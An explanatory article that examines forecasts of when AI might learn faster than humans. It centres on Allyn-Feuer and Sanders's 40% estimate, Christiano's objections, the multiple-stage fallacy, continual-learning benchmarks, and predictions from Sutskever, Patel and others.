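# Forecasting the algorithmic breakthroughs that would let AI learn faster than humans

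## What event are these forecasts about?

Modern artificial intelligence (AI) systems get most of their abilities from machine learning. Engineers give a program a large amount of data or practice, and an automatic procedure adjusts the program until it performs well. These systems can now write software, play chess and hold conversations, but they usually need far more experience than a person to learn a skill. Some forecasts of advanced AI therefore depend on whether researchers invent a method that lets machines learn new skills at least as quickly as people do.

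*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) gives the best-known explicit estimate. It defines transformative AGI as artificial general intelligence that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, and splits its arrival by 2043 into ten steps. It gives a 40% chance to the step "We invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans", assuming somebody has already found the basic algorithms. "Faster" can mean at least four things here, and a forecaster who is confident about one of them may reasonably think another unlikely. Telling them apart takes some knowledge of what happens inside a model when it learns.

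### How current models learn

A neural network uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, to turn an input (such as some text) into an output (such as a guess at the next word). The numbers start out random, and training gradually adjusts them to improve the outputs. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, go through two main kinds of training.

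Pre-training is the first and largest stage. The model predicts the next word in a passage, and the training procedure then adjusts every weight slightly to make the real word more probable. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar, facts and a good deal of problem-solving.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a checking program or a human rater scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's weights so that the better attempts become more likely. According to Dwarkesh Patel's essay *The data black hole at the center of AI*, one common method generates hundreds to thousands of attempts per task, while a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The model also needs some chance of finding a correct solution, because otherwise there is nothing to reward.

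Developers normally freeze a model's weights once it is on the market. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a chatbot it did a good job has no effect on the weights. A released model can still do in-context learning, which means picking up a task from its working text. For example, a user pastes in a few worked examples or a manual, and the model follows the pattern. No stored parameter changes, so the model loses the skill once the text is gone. Developers partly compensate by having the surrounding software save notes and paste them into later conversations.

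Continual learning is the name for what is missing: lasting improvement from experience after release, as a person improves on the job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) writes it as an update rule,

$$(\theta_{n+1}, s_{n+1}) = U_n(\theta_n, s_n, e_n),$$

where θ stands for the weights, s for whatever the system keeps outside them (notes, saved procedures), e for the new experience and U for the way the system turns experience into changes. Either θ or s can carry the learning. Changing θ runs into catastrophic forgetting, a problem that researchers described in 1989: training on new material overwrites the old. Changing only s avoids that, but it may not get very far. The exam consists of 120 professional tasks with five levels each, and later levels build on earlier work. With frozen weights, saved notes and one chance to revise after feedback, the best system passed 47.7% of the levels.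 That score mixes learning with plain ability, since a model that already knew the job would pass too.

*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) isolated the learning better. It gave models 200 grid puzzles based on 25 recurring rules, then tested them on new puzzles, some with the old rules and some with 100 rules the models had never met. Each system was compared with the same system when its memory was wiped before every puzzle. On the unfamiliar rules, keeping notes did little or nothing to reduce the models' penalties for wrong answers and demonstrations, but updating the weights of one small model reduced its penalties by 29%. That model was trained to imitate a stronger one that had expert guidance, so the result is evidence that weights can hold a transferable skill, and weaker evidence that a system could find such a skill unaided.

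Continual learning concerns whether learning lasts, not how fast it happens. A model could keep improving for years and still need a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn each new skill.

### Four meanings of "faster"

*Sample efficiency* is how little experience (words, games, hours of practice) a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. *Compute efficiency* is how little computation it needs. *Calendar-time speed* is how soon it reaches that level, regardless of how much experience or computation it uses. Learning can also be faster collectively, when many copies of one system gather experience at once and *pool* what each has learned.

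The chess program AlphaZero learned to play well within hours, but it needed millions of games to do so. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started a network from random moves, gave it only the rules, and had it play against itself with the result of each game as the reward. After four hours it outperformed Stockfish, the 2016 computer champion. A machine had already beaten the human world chess champion in 1997. The whole run took nine hours and 44 million games.

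AlphaZero learned chess in less time than any person ever has, but it played far more games to do so. Someone who played ten games a day for fifty years would finish about 180,000, and AlphaZero played about 240 times that many. The comparison is rough because human players also study books and other people's games, which AlphaZero did not, but even a generous allowance for that would not close the gap.

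Computation is harder to compare. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips to generate the games and another 64 to train the network. A single chip would have taken roughly five years to generate the same games, so part of AlphaZero's speed by the clock came from the amount of hardware DeepMind used. Researchers haven't settled whether the run used more computation than a grandmaster's brain does in a career. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the brain at 10^20 to 10^21 operations per second, and they think several other experts' estimates of the computation human-level AI needs are too low by many orders of magnitude.

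AlphaZero also pooled experience. All 5,000 chips played with the latest version of one network, and all their games were used to improve it. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton (2023) describes how thousands of identical agents can look at different data and average their weight changes, which people cannot do with their brains. He credits this with letting chatbots learn thousands of times more than any one person. Pooling reduces calendar time by multiplying experience, but it does not increase how much any one copy learns from a single game.

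A commercial version already runs in programming. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the coding tool Cursor updates its model, Composer. In a cycle of about five hours, the team collects billions of tokens (fragments of words) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, checks the new version for regressions and releases it. In a test against the earlier version, the rate at which the model's edits stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, a modest gain from that much experience. Pooling experience across copies also helps least with knowledge that only one copy needs. Patel's earlier essay *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) lists sharing across copies as one of AI's key advantages, but argues that people underrate how much skill is specific to one company and one context.

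Some learning is serial, which means each attempt must wait for the result of the one before. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give the example of a cook who bakes a hundred soufflés and corrects the technique after each. An AI cook can do that no faster than a person, because each soufflé needs the same time in the oven. Baking all hundred at once in separate ovens wouldn't help, because they would all be made with the same uncorrected technique.

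Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 40% is the chance of finding a way for AI to learn faster than humans in calendar time, not the chance that AI will need as few examples as people do. They restate this step as training computers to do human tasks "without sequential reinforcement learning", by using simulations, huge recordings of people at work, or many agents that share one model. They say outright that an AI can be far less sample-efficient than a person and still overtake people by learning from many more examples, and give AlphaZero as an example. They do expect AGI to require massive progress in sample efficiency, but they count that progress as part of the earlier step, inventing the basic algorithms.

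### Where to set the bar

A forecaster also has to decide whether matching human learning is enough. Any system that exceeds people on some measure has also matched them on it, so exceeding can never be the more probable of the two. By the calendar the difference is large. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reckon that a system which learned exactly as people do would need 20 to 30 years of study and work before it could handle complex jobs, so if one appeared in 2035 it would still be a student in 2043. (Copying the first graduate would then be quick, which is not true of human graduates.)

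Merely matching human sample efficiency would be momentous wherever an AI can practice on a computer. AlphaZero's machines, working in parallel, played as many games as the fifty-year player in a little over two minutes. A system that needed only as many games as a human would lose some of that speed if it had to learn from each game before starting the next, but it would hardly need decades.

Breadth matters at least as much. If the event is "a machine learns one demanding skill in less calendar time than a person", it had already happened by 2017. Silver and colleagues applied one algorithm to chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and beat the leading program in each. But they trained a separate copy from scratch for each game, so nothing learned in chess helped in shogi. Games also suit this approach unusually well, because a computer can play them at almost no cost and a simple rule decides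 who won. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders contrast the nine hours of chess training with self-driving cars, which by their account Waymo had worked on for 14 years as of 2023 without reaching human-level performance. The event they forecast covers the skills of a whole economy, from chemist to summer camp counselor. A forecast is hard to score unless it specifies where its event falls between one game and nearly all work.

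Inventing a method is also different from putting it to use. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders define transformative AGI by 2043 as systems that exist and operate at scale by then. A convincing laboratory demonstration in December 2042 would count as an invention but would come too late to change their final answer.

Adding any of these stricter conditions can only lower a probability or leave it unchanged, because every event that meets the stricter condition also meets the looser one. The meanings of "faster" are not related in this way, since a system can learn faster than humans in one sense but not in another. AlphaZero learned quickly in clock time but needed a very large number of games. A robot cook with human sample efficiency would need no more practice dishes than a human, but might take just as long to learn. Switching from one meaning to another can therefore raise or lower a forecast,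 and two people who answer 90% and 10% may be using different meanings rather than disagreeing.

### What the probability means

A probability for a one-off event expresses a degree of belief, since nobody can rerun the next two decades and count the outcomes. Someone who gives the event a 40% probability should be indifferent between winning a prize if it happens and winning the same prize if they draw a red ball from an urn where 40 of the 100 balls are red.

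A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened. It equals the chance of both events divided by the chance of the condition. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, for example, give the basic algorithms a 60% chance by 2043, and fast learning a 40% chance if those algorithms are found. In 100 equally likely futures, somebody finds the algorithms in 60, and fast learning follows in 24 of those. Suppose, for illustration, that in 15 of the 24 the method comes early enough for wide use before the deadline. The same forecaster could then answer 40%, 24% or 15% without changing any beliefs. The 40% assumes the algorithms are found, the 24% is the chance that both inventions happen, and the 15% also requires wide use by the deadline.

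Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiply ten such numbers and get 0.4%. This is valid only if each number is conditional on the steps before it, so a forecaster has to imagine a world where those steps have already happened. A world that has found the algorithms for general intelligence by 2043 is probably one where AI research has gone well in general, so fast learning should be more likely there than in the average future. Estimating the odds for the average future instead is one of two errors that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders warn against, and they believe they have avoided it.

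Whether to trust a forecaster's 40% depends partly on their calibration. A forecaster is well calibrated if about 40% of the events they gave a 40% chance happened, and likewise for their other numbers. A single outcome is almost no evidence of calibration, since a 40% event could easily happen or not happen. Both forecasters offer a track record. Sanders finished 15th of roughly 10,000 sign-ups in SciCast, a technology forecasting tournament (most of the 10,000 did not stay active), and Allyn-Feuer warned in print in January 2020 that the new coronavirus could become a pandemic. Both credit part of their record to luck. A tournament rank measures skill relative to other entrants on questions that resolved soon enough to be scored, so it is only indirect evidence of how well someone can forecast whether a technology will be invented within twenty years.

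## Where does the 40% estimate come from, and does it hold up?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote their paper in June 2023 for a contest that Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, held to test its own views on advanced AI. The judges' estimates of the chance that transformative AGI would arrive by 2043 ranged from about 10% to about 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated 0.4%, about a twenty-fifth of the lowest judge's estimate.

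The table below gives their ten steps, and its right-hand column multiplies the numbers as it goes down.

| Step | Chance, given the steps above | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| We invent algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% | 60% |
| We invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
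| We invent cheap, good robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% |
| We massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

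The last five rows are about delay. The 70% for wars, for example, is the chance that no war delays the arrival past 2043, which is a much easier condition to meet than there being no wars at all.

Fast learning has the second-lowest probability in the table, but changing it has little effect on the final estimate. Treating fast learning as certain once the algorithms exist raises the total from 0.4% to 1.0% (0.999% before rounding, which is still consistent with the "<1%" in the paper's title). Treating the algorithms as certain too raises it only to 1.7%, and the total passes 10% only if the $25-an-hour cost is also treated as certain. The 40% could therefore be badly wrong while the final estimate is roughly right, or the reverse, so anyone interested in fast learning has to judge that step separately.

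### The argument behind the 40%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that people need 20 to 30 years of study and work, much of it serial, to do complex jobs. An AI that learned the same way would probably not be ready by 2043 unless researchers found the algorithms very soon. They therefore claim that transformative AGI by that date depends critically on training methods "with no real human analogue".

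Faster chips don't shorten a soufflé's time in the oven, so Allyn-Feuer and Sanders consider three ways around the wait.

An AI could practise in a simulation, where baking a virtual soufflé takes a fraction of a second. AlphaZero learned chess this way. In an online discussion of the paper, Sanders said this was possible because a computer can efficiently model the state of the game and work out the reward. Driving meets neither condition very well. Simulated streets differ from real ones, so companies must send out fleets of cars to collect data. Working out the reward is expensive too, because companies pay test drivers and labellers to judge what the car did rather than let it learn from real collisions.

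An AI could also learn from large collections of recordings of people at work. It wouldn't have to wait for each soufflé to bake, and it could process thousands of hours of video in parallel. But experts rarely get into the situations that beginners do. A cook who overbeats the egg whites has to know what to do next, and a library of perfect soufflés may not show that. Recordings can probably supply a large part of a skill, but the AI would still need some practice to learn how to recover from its own mistakes.

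The third way is for many copies to practise at once and share what they learn. Extra ovens help when each copy tries something different. Suppose a cook needs a hundred half-hour attempts in a row, which takes 50 hours. With 10,000 ovens, an AI could try 10,000 combinations of temperature, timing and mixing at once, keep what worked, and start a second round from there. If ten such rounds teach as much as the cook's hundred attempts, the AI needs five hours. It will always need at least half an hour, because even a single round takes that long.

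The 40% estimate was not calculated from these three possibilities. Sanders called the forecasts "rough educated guesses". He saw no insurmountable barrier to fast learning, but expected it to be hard, as with self-driving cars. He also expected that nobody would do the work for many tasks, since so many jobs that could have been automated haven't been. He was "pretty open to updating higher", and said his coauthor was somewhat more negative about this step than he was.

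The step is also harder than its wording suggests because it covers nearly all human work. An AI that learned programming, accounting and chemistry in a week each would still fail if it needed fifteen years to learn most jobs that involve looking after people. Sanders said he struggled to imagine an AlphaZero-like system becoming the world's best swimming instructor through massively parallel trial and error on children. He acknowledged that this might be a failure of imagination, and that an AI that first became excellent at AI research might find another way. The 40% is largely a forecast about the skills that are slowest to learn, and is much less informative about how soon AI will learn skills it can practise on a computer.

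The fast-learning step also overlaps with the algorithms step before it. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had earlier led a safety team at OpenAI, asked what the 60% for "algorithms" meant, since it seemed odd to doubt that any algorithm could work given unlimited time and computing power. Sanders replied that the 60% was for algorithms able to learn nearly any human task with realistic amounts of both. But requiring a realistic amount of time makes part of the fast-learning problem belong to the algorithms step. The steps stay separate if "realistic" means something like the length of a human childhood and education. If it means short enough to be useful by the 2040s, then passing the first step solves most of the second, and 40% is too low because it counts the same difficulty twice.

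### Christiano's objections

Christiano thought it barely plausible that serial learning time would be a serious obstacle. A person can learn most physical skills from scratch in ten years, and the forecast covered twenty. People can also learn a new physical skill, such as operating an unfamiliar machine, within tens of hours because they carry over what they learned elsewhere. An AI could carry over even more, from predicting what experts do, practicing in simulated environments and doing shorter real tasks.

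Christiano then considered parallel practice, which he noted was already the dominant way of doing reinforcement learning. Developers can easily run tens of thousands of copies of a system. He thought it extremely likely that 10,000 copies could cut the serial time at least tenfold, and a tenfold cut would be enough. Extrapolating from existing methods, he guessed that an AI might need about 10,000 practice rounds in sequence, with vast numbers of copies working in each round. If each round lasts an hour, the total is about 14 months.

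For research and development, his argument didn't depend on the copies. People can do research after about twenty years of experience. If AI systems run ten times as fast as people, and most of the relevant software and hardware environments can be sped up to match, an AI that learned no better than a person would be ready in about two years.

Sanders agreed with nearly all of this but still disagreed about feedback from the real world. He wrote that AI could learn skills very fast from reading, thinking or simulation, but would be slower to learn skills that depend on expensive, rare or delayed feedback. For example, companies very rarely appoint a chief executive with less than two years of experience, however clever and well read, and Sanders thought the need for experience was at least partly real. Executives spend years learning to deal with customers, suppliers, shareholders and staff.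 An AI could perhaps shorten this by managing a thousand companies at once and pooling the lessons, but that would be an example of the superhuman learning that the step requires.

Christiano's estimate depends heavily on the speed of feedback. If each of the 10,000 rounds takes a day instead of an hour, the total rises from 14 months to 27 years, and even an AI that started in 2023 would miss the deadline. Christiano anticipated something like this, but found it hard to think of physical tasks that don't give rich feedback within an hour. That seems right for cooking, driving or plumbing, but less obviously right for running a company or helping a troubled pupil through a school year.

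But the figure of 10,000 rounds describes existing algorithms, and this step assumes we already have much better ones. Human executives learn from a few dozen important decisions, from watching other people and from what they already know, rather than from 10,000 annual reports. An AI with human-like learning ability could do the same, and also use its speed and its copies. Christiano's argument seems stronger for most jobs, and Sanders's for jobs whose consequences take months to appear and can't be simulated. Whether the step fails depends on how many jobs are of the second kind.

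Christiano himself thought AI was much worse than people at learning quickly, and would probably transform the world long before it caught up. On this view, nobody needs to invent fast learning, because enough experience and computing power make up for slow learning. The two men were partly talking about different events. Christiano had in mind AI with an enormous effect on the economy, while the paper required AI that could do nearly every job. Sanders said he would have given higher probabilities for a looser definition. A commenter who thought the contest was really about AI dangerous enough to threaten humanity got 4% after removing the steps for cost and robots, and 9% after also removing chips and power. Changing the definition this way affects the total far more than any argument about fast learning does.

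### Why the date of the algorithms matters

When Christiano asked why serial learning would be a problem at all over twenty years, Sanders agreed that it would not be if AGI already existed. It becomes a problem if AGI arrives late, because an AGI developed in 2038 would have only a few years to learn nearly every human job. He described the step as closely tied to when AGI is developed.

In Sanders's explanation, the 40% is the probability that the learning can finish before 2043, which depends on when it starts. The estimate's wording, "We invent a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans", makes it sound like the probability of an invention that either happens or doesn't.

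Christiano, trying to work out what the authors meant, suggested that they might have a range of delays in mind: a 10% chance that serial learning adds less than a year, 40% that it adds one to ten years, 30% for ten to twenty years and 20% for more than twenty. These are not numbers that the authors gave, but they make a useful illustration. Suppose the chance is spread evenly within each range, and count the delays that would end by the start of 2043:

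- If the algorithms arrive at the start of 2025, there are 18 years left. That covers both shorter ranges and eight-tenths of the range from ten to twenty years, so the chance is 10 + 40 + 24 = 74%.
- If they arrive in 2033, ten years are left and the chance is 50%.
- If they arrive in 2038, five years are left. That covers the shortest range and four-ninths of the next one, which gives about 28%.

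On the same assumptions, the chance is 40% if the algorithms arrive in early 2035 and about 68% if they arrive at the start of 2027. Someone who accepts the rest of the paper's reasoning could therefore give almost any answer from 28% to 74%, depending on when they expect the algorithms to arrive.

A second consequence is that the estimate should fall as years pass without the algorithms, even if nobody learns anything new about how hard fast learning is, and rise if the deadline moves back. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of transformative AGI by 2100 at 41%, about a hundred times their figure for 2043, although the extra decades help with every step, not only this one. When asked about 2053, Sanders guessed 3% "without much thought" and said one advantage of the ten extra years was the time to train from slow and expensive real-world feedback. So the 40% is not the chance that humanity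 will ever find a way for machines to learn faster than people, and it can't serve as a yearly chance of a breakthrough without a good deal of extra work.

### Is it a mistake to multiply ten steps?

Many readers rejected the paper's method before they got to any particular step. The rule that the authors used is sound. For any ten events,

$$P(A_1, A_2, \ldots, A_{10}) = P(A_1) \times P(A_2 \mid A_1) \times \cdots \times P(A_{10} \mid A_1, \ldots, A_9),$$

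where the bar means "given that". The left-hand side is the chance that all ten events happen. Trouble starts if a forecaster puts the wrong numbers on the right, or if the thing they care about could happen without all ten.

In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist known for his warnings about superintelligence, described how this goes wrong in practice. His main example was an August 2015 article in which the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination. Silver listed six stages and gave Trump a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to a little under 2%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of the six. Silver's numbers would then have left a 25% chance, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, were at about 75%. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the same argument, breaks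 the 75% down into roughly an 80% chance of collecting enough delegates and a 90% chance of then surviving the convention.

Yudkowsky blamed three habits. People fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had gone well. They overlook other routes to the same result. They also prefer moderate probabilities, so a long enough list of stages makes anything look unlikely. A careful forecaster who has read about overconfidence may be especially reluctant to give any stage 90%.

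The fallacy has critics. Yudkowsky's harshest example was an estimate by the blogger Jeff Kaufman of the odds that cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) will work. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (jefftk, 2016), Kaufman treated Yudkowsky's list as a description of one way to get a model wrong. It doesn't follow that everyone who multiplies stages gets it wrong that way. In a discussion on Kaufman's Facebook page, a former participant in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that its top forecasters had used the method all the time. Businesses also use it to estimate how many visitors to a website will buy something, but they can check each stage against their own data, which nobody can do for AGI. Naming the fallacy is therefore not an argument against the paper, and one has to look for the three mistakes in its numbers.

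#### Steps that rise and fall together

A later discussion of the fallacy gives an example of how large the first mistake can be. A jar holds a hundred jelly beans, and they are equally likely to be all red, all green or all blue. The chance that all hundred are blue is one in three, because the colour of one bean determines the colour of the rest. Someone who treats the beans as independent would multiply one-third by itself a hundred times and conclude that a hundred blue beans are practically impossible.

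AI research is less extreme, but the same thing can happen. Suppose half of all futures are good for AI research. In those, the algorithms have a 90% chance of arriving, and if they do, fast learning has a 70% chance. In the other half, the chances are 30% and 10%. Averaged over all futures, the chances are 60% and 40%, the same as in the paper, and multiplying them gives 24%. But both things happen in 63% of the good futures and 3% of the bad ones, which is 33% overall. Fast learning has a 55% chance in futures where the algorithms have arrived, because most of those futures are good ones. A forecaster who wrote down 40% would have mistakenly averaged over all futures instead of only those where the algorithms arrived.

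Allyn-Feuer and Sanders appear to have tried to avoid this mistake. Sanders said that their forecast for chips and power would be far below 46% if it did not assume the earlier steps, and their paper assigns a higher risk of war and regulation to worlds that are close to AGI. But a commenter pointed out that much of their estimate for war depended on Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made today. Taiwan would presumably matter less if the world had already completed the fifth step, a massive expansion of chip production. Sanders called this a great criticism and conceded that their number might be too closely anchored to the current distribution of production. So their conditioning was incomplete in at least one place, and Yudkowsky would expect other gaps.

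An opposing effect would lower the 40% estimate for fast learning. If transformative AGI by 2043 is as unlikely as the authors believe, then in most futures where the algorithms arrive by 2043, they arrive late in that period, leaving less time for learning. It is hard to tell which effect is larger without knowing what dates the authors had in mind.

#### Other ways to get there

The product of ten steps equals the chance of transformative AGI only if every step is necessary. Fast learning may not be. If there is some chance *r* of meeting the deadline without it, then the right number for the second row of the table is

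$$0.4 + 0.6\,r.$$

If *r* is a quarter, for example, 40% becomes 55%. Sanders's remark that serial learning would not be a problem for an AGI that existed in 2023 suggests that *r* is above zero, unless the 40% already includes cases where slow learning finishes in time. The wording of the step fits either reading.

The authors answered that they had chosen steps general enough to cover many different paths, and they repeatedly asked critics to name a path that the list left out. In response, one commenter argued that the last five rows allow for disasters that throw the world off course, but no row allows for surprises that put it back on course. His three examples were an international race to build AGI, an expensive early AGI that is good enough at science to supply the missing breakthroughs, and an economic boom that pours money into the field. Giving each a 5% chance of success raises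 the total from 0.4% to about 14%, and even giving each a 1% chance raises it above 3%.

Sanders replied that the paper had not explicitly given any probability to such scenarios, that doing so was very reasonable, and that it produces much higher numbers. That is a large concession for a paper with "<1%" in its title. The commenter's 5% figures are also guesses, and he granted that a world that is off course may be off by decades, in which case an ordinary boost would not be enough. His calculation still shows that a result as small as 0.4% depends heavily on small chances that the paper left out. The 40% estimate is less exposed to this problem because it is much larger.

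The same caution applies to arguments that list alternative routes to success. A forum essay, *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage*, points out that slightly underestimating each step in a chain makes the product too low, and slightly overestimating each alternative route makes the chance that at least one works too high. Ten independent routes with a 5% chance each give a 40% chance that at least one works. If a forecaster puts each route at 10% instead, which seems a small mistake, the answer rises to 65%.

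#### Passing every test, or passing on average

Christiano's deepest objection was that the steps are not separate tests. He compared the paper's method to asking whether the sum of five normally distributed quantities will be above its average, and answering that each quantity has to be above its own average. If the quantities are independent, the chance of that is one in 32. But the sum is above its average half the time, because a high value for one quantity can make up for a low value for another.

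Sanders objected that he and Allyn-Feuer had multiplied conditional probabilities, as one should. Christiano answered that this didn't help. In his example, one could correctly calculate the chance that all five quantities are above average and still be answering a different question. He thought better algorithms could make up for having fewer chips, and smarter AI could make up for clumsier robots.

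Learning speed seems to fit Christiano's picture well. A slow learner that arrives in 2028 has more time to learn than a fast one that arrives in 2040. A system that needs a lot of experience may get it from a very good simulator or a very large fleet. The authors allowed for such trade-offs in the cost step, where, as Sanders explained, they averaged over a wide range of possible computing needs. However, they gave fast learning a single number. Averaging over arrival dates and kinds of job would have been more work, but it would have shown what the 40% depends on.

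Other readers asked for error bars. One suggested, half-jokingly, that an honest range for the final answer might be 0.1% to 50%. Sanders didn't see the point, since AGI will either arrive by 2043 or not, and 0.4% already expresses his uncertainty. He is right for a single bet, because one probability is enough to decide which odds to accept. But uncertainty about the inputs can change what that probability should be. Suppose a forecast has ten steps of 57.5% each, which multiply to 0.4%. The forecaster suspects they have been either too pessimistic or too optimistic throughout, so that all ten numbers should be 20 points higher or all ten 20 points lower, with equal chances. The product is nearly 8% in the first case and practically zero in the second. The average is about 4%, ten times the original answer.

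All of these problems grow with the number of steps. Only one step comes before fast learning, so they weaken the 40% much less than the 0.4%. The main reasons to distrust the 40% are its overlap with the algorithms step, its dependence on an unstated date, and the quality of the examples behind it.

### Driving, walking and radiology since 2023

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders supported their pessimism with tasks that had taken AI longer than people expected, such as driving, walking and reading medical scans. Driving was their main example of slow learning. Teenagers learn to drive in months, but by 2023 companies had spent many years and billions of dollars on cars that still could not drive everywhere.

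A commenter replied that teenagers have spent years learning to recognise objects before they touch a steering wheel, and that a single training run for a car's network is probably shorter than a course of driving lessons. Sanders answered that the training run was never the slow part. The slow part is the cycle of putting cars on the road, gathering data, retraining and sending them out again. That is a fair description of calendar-time learning, and it is the right comparison for his purpose. (How much driving experience each of them needs is a separate matter.)

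Christiano had a better objection. The paper had already argued that existing algorithms are not good enough for AGI and that existing computers are far too weak. Either shortfall would explain the slow progress of driverless cars, even if serial learning played no part. And because the 40% estimate assumes that the algorithms exist, the slow progress of cars that lacked them is poor evidence about it.

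Driverless cars have advanced unevenly since then. Sanders wrote in 2023 that he regularly took rides around San Francisco with Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company. California suspended Cruise's permits that October, and General Motors stopped funding the service at the end of 2024. Waymo has done better, opening driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020, in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024, and in Austin and Atlanta in 2025. The shorter gaps between launches suggest that some of what the cars and the company learn in one city carries over to the next, although money and permits also affect the pace.

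Sanders had said in advance how he would interpret such news. If driverless taxis were common across the United States by 2030 but still rare in the rest of the world, that would match his existing views. Continued trouble with crowded car parks and unusual situations would make him more pessimistic about AGI. If the cars could quickly learn to drive in new places with new signs and rules, and spread rapidly across all countries, that would be a strong reason for optimism. Waymo's record up to 2025 best fits the first scenario, so by his criteria there is little reason to change the 40% yet, though the test will not be complete for several years.

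Walking is a better case for the optimists. Engineers now routinely teach legged robots to walk by training thousands of simulated copies at once and then moving the trained network to a real machine. Robots can therefore learn this physical skill mostly in simulation. In April 2025 humanoid robots ran a half-marathon in Beijing alongside human runners, and the fastest robot finished in about two hours and forty minutes, with human attendants. But walking comes close to meeting Sanders's two conditions for AlphaZero, because physics programs can model a robot's legs and the ground fairly well, and a computer can easily tell when the robot has fallen over. Egg whites are harder to model than legs, and frightened children in a swimming pool are much harder, so success with walking supports the use of simulation but doesn't show how many other skills robots can learn that way.

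In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better than them within five years. Software did become good at reading many kinds of scan, yet American hospitals were still short of radiologists in 2025. This is partly because radiologists do much besides reading scans, and hospitals have to deal with regulators, insurers and legal liability. The example is a reason not to expect a whole job to disappear once a machine can do its central task. But it has little to do with learning speed, and it doesn't show that the machine needed decades of serial practice.

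Sanders also listed things he predicts AI will not do by 2030, and several test the fast-learning step more directly than radiology does. They include driving in any country, teaching swimming, getting into a 2017 Toyota Prius and driving it, cleaning his home, working in a shop, and doing all of his 2023 job at OpenAI. The OpenAI job needs no robot, and much of its feedback arrives within minutes on a computer, so AI could do it well before the others without giving us much evidence about whether it could learn to make a soufflé. A machine that learned to clean an unfamiliar home after a short demonstration would be much stronger evidence against the authors' doubts.

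## What numbers have other experts, surveys and prediction markets given?

In the November 2025 interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist until 2024, when to expect a system that could "learn as well as a human and subsequently, as a result, become superhuman". Sutskever replied "I think like 5 to 20" years, or between late 2030 and late 2045.

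He attached no probability to the range. If he meant a 10% chance that the system would take less than five years and a 10% chance that it would take more than twenty, his middle estimate would be ten years, and the system would have about an 84% chance of existing by the start of 2043. If he meant a 25% chance on each side, it would have about a 70% chance. Both figures assume that taking half as long as expected is about as likely as taking twice as long.

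Both look much more optimistic than 40%, but the event Sutskever predicts is closer to inventing the algorithms, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave 60%, than to their 40% step. He has in mind a learner that hasn't learned the jobs yet, which he compared to a superintelligent 15-year-old who is eager but knows very little, and who becomes a programmer or a doctor through trial and error at work.

He has made only some of his reasons public. He thinks today's models generalise dramatically worse than people, and that current methods will keep improving for a while and then peter out. He takes people's ability to learn as proof that a better method exists. He says he has opinions about what it is but can't discuss them. He also acknowledges that the problem may be harder if human neurons do more computation than researchers think.

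### Learning on the job

In June 2025, Patel (2025) forecast a more precisely defined event, offering an even bet that by 2032 AI would learn on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human" in any white-collar work. His test was that after six months, an AI video editor should understand his preferences, channel and audience as well as a human editor would.

Patel saw no obvious way to build this into current models, but seven years seemed a long time to him, since OpenAI had released GPT-1, a distant ancestor of ChatGPT, only seven years earlier. If the yearly chance stayed constant, his 50% by the end of 2032 would become about 80% by the start of 2043. But he expects the yearly chance to fall sharply after 2030, because developers can't keep quadrupling their training computation every year. His estimate for 2043 is therefore probably between 50% and 80%, for office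 work alone.

Several people replied with views on the same event, so their views are the easiest to compare directly. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, gave the event a 50% chance of happening by the end of 2028. He thought this was his only serious disagreement with the person he was replying to. He expects AI to take over AI research and speed it up, so that an innovation that seems to belong in 2032 would arrive within months.

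In Kokotajlo's scenario, developers first train models on recent work experience every week, then every day, and later find a more elegant method. Cursor already updates its coding model more than once a day.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, was inclined to bet on a date before 2032 if he and Patel could agree on the details. In *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, he doubted that the solution would look much like human learning, and expected very long working texts, curated examples and purpose-built tools to do the same job first. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, gave long timelines a high probability, but thought this limitation might last only until "someone discovers a magic trick".

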